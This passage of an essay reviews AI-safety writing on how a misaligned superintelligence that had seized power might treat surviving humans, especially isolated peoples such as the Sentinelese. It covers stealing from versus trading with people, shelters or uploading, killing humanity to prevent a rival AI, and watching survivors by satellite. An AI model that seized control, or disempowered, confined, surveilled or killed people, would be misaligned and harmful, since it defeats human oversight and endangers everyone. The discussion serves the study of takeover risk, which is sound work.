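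*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between stealing from them and trading with them. If people can run away, theft drives off producers and cuts the AI's future income, so it steals less. If people are trapped, it takes some of what they make but not all. People can also make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to live on. A patient AI would then pay in advance for goods it could have stolen.

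All of this applies only if the AI wants what people produce. Isolated peoples produce only what they need, so an AI would have nothing to steal or buy from them. But it could still want their land. If a family fled a site with nickel under it, the AI would lose no income, because the nickel would still be there.

### Survival without power

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) argues that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity will probably survive but lose power to AIs. People would live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, and AIs would keep almost everything else. Nesov points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because people have a use for them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for us, and so no reason to run anything like a factory farm. With advanced technology, keeping people comfortable would take few more resources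 than keeping them alive.

The prediction depends on AIs having at least a slight wish for humanity to continue. Nesov thinks training on human writing could give them that wish, since most people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. A commenter answered that AIs trained on human data might instead copy how humans have behaved, including how we have treated indigenous peoples. Nesov's defenders replied that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be more than enough to save us.

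But an AI that wants *humanity* to survive won't necessarily protect every person or every people. Greenblatt compares three ways to preserve humanity. Preserving the Earth would use the most resources, though he still expects it to use less than a billionth of the total. Moving people into shelters would use less. *Uploading* them, which means scanning their brains and running the minds on computers, might use only a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about humans could choose shelters or uploading and let the oceans boil.

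Yudkowsky's figures imply that a shelter could run on little energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food wastes a lot of energy, so the requirement would be many times higher, but feeding people would still take far less energy than lighting a whole planet.

Moving isolated peoples to a shelter would end their isolation. Somebody or something would have to find them, enter the forest and take them away, much as officials once did with the Hongana Manyawa on Halmahera. A superintelligence could presumably vaccinate them first, so fewer would die of influenza. They would still lose the forest, and they could not know that the removal was meant to save them.

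An AI might also overlook isolated people. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never do a good job of tiny tasks that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. Only about one person in 800,000 is isolated, and many of them hide. An AI trying to rescue humanity could count the effort as a success once it had rounded up everyone else.

Nesov suggests that a superintelligence willing to devote very few resources to humanity could let everyone die and start humanity again later from genetic data, using internet archives to restore its culture. People outside digital society would mostly be missing from the copy. Much about an accountant in Lisbon could be reconstructed from what she and her friends had posted, but a language spoken by a few hundred people in the Javari Valley that no outsider has recorded would be lost permanently.

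So for isolated peoples to go on living as they do now, the AI would have to care about what people want, not just whether some of them exist. Greenblatt thinks much of an AI's motive for keeping humans alive would be respect for their preferences. Others in the discussion thought respecting preferences was a very narrow target, since an AI could be kind to people in many ways they would hate.

### Would the AI watch the survivors?

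An AI that spared people might still want to be sure they never became dangerous. People armed with bows are no threat today, but an AI planning for millions of years would have to consider their descendants. A population of 10,000 survivors growing by 1 per cent a year would reach 8 billion in less than 1,400 years.

Soares argues that the risk of humans creating a rival superintelligence gives the AI another reason to kill them. In a footnote, he writes that taking humans apart sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could catch every such attempt, especially when clever people would be trying to evade it. Another writer replied in the comments that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and that running them would not take much energy compared with what the human's body uses. If the police for each person used 100 watts, guarding all 8 billion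 people would take 800 gigawatts. That is about 4 per cent of the world's current energy use, and a trivial amount for an AI with even a small part of the Sun's output.

Soares's comparison looks weaker still for isolated peoples. An AI would have to find every hidden group before it could kill them all, and finding them is also the hard part of watching them. Once it knew where they were, it could check on them from orbit. Building a computer takes mines, furnaces and a great many workers, all of which are easy to see from above. A weekly satellite pass would probably be enough to monitor a village of 50 gardeners.

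If an AI controlled every chip factory and power plant, survivors could not build a rival, whatever they thought or said. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. A very secure AI might therefore have no need to watch anyone closely. But it would have little reason not to, since even a tiny risk to its power would justify surveillance that used so few resources.

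Monitoring would turn into government if the survivors began to develop technology. An AI that stopped them from smelting metal or building radios would be enforcing a rule on them, even if it never spoke to them and they didn't know it was responsible. Soares thinks humanity is unlikely to end up confined to the solar system with permanently low technology, mainly because he expects us to be dead. His critics think such limits would be unnecessary because an AI could let people have advanced technology and remain safe while giving up very little.

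Nesov goes further and expects any surviving humans to live under superintelligent government whether or not there has been a takeover. Nesov doesn't think this has to feel like oppression, because people follow the laws of physics in every detail without feeling that their choices are forced. The comparison holds only while the government's rules stay in the background. Unlike the laws of physics, those rules would serve the government's aims and could change, including rules about a forest where isolated people live.

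Under an AI that took power, life for a people like the Sentinelese could resemble their life now under India's patrols. The AI might watch from further away and keep outsiders off the island more reliably, if any outsiders were left. The Sentinelese would be less secure in one respect, because nobody could take the AI to court or vote it out if it found a use for the island.

An offline farmer would probably get closer attention than isolated people would. She has never used a computer, but she knows that computers exist, and there may be thousands of broken ones in the nearest town.
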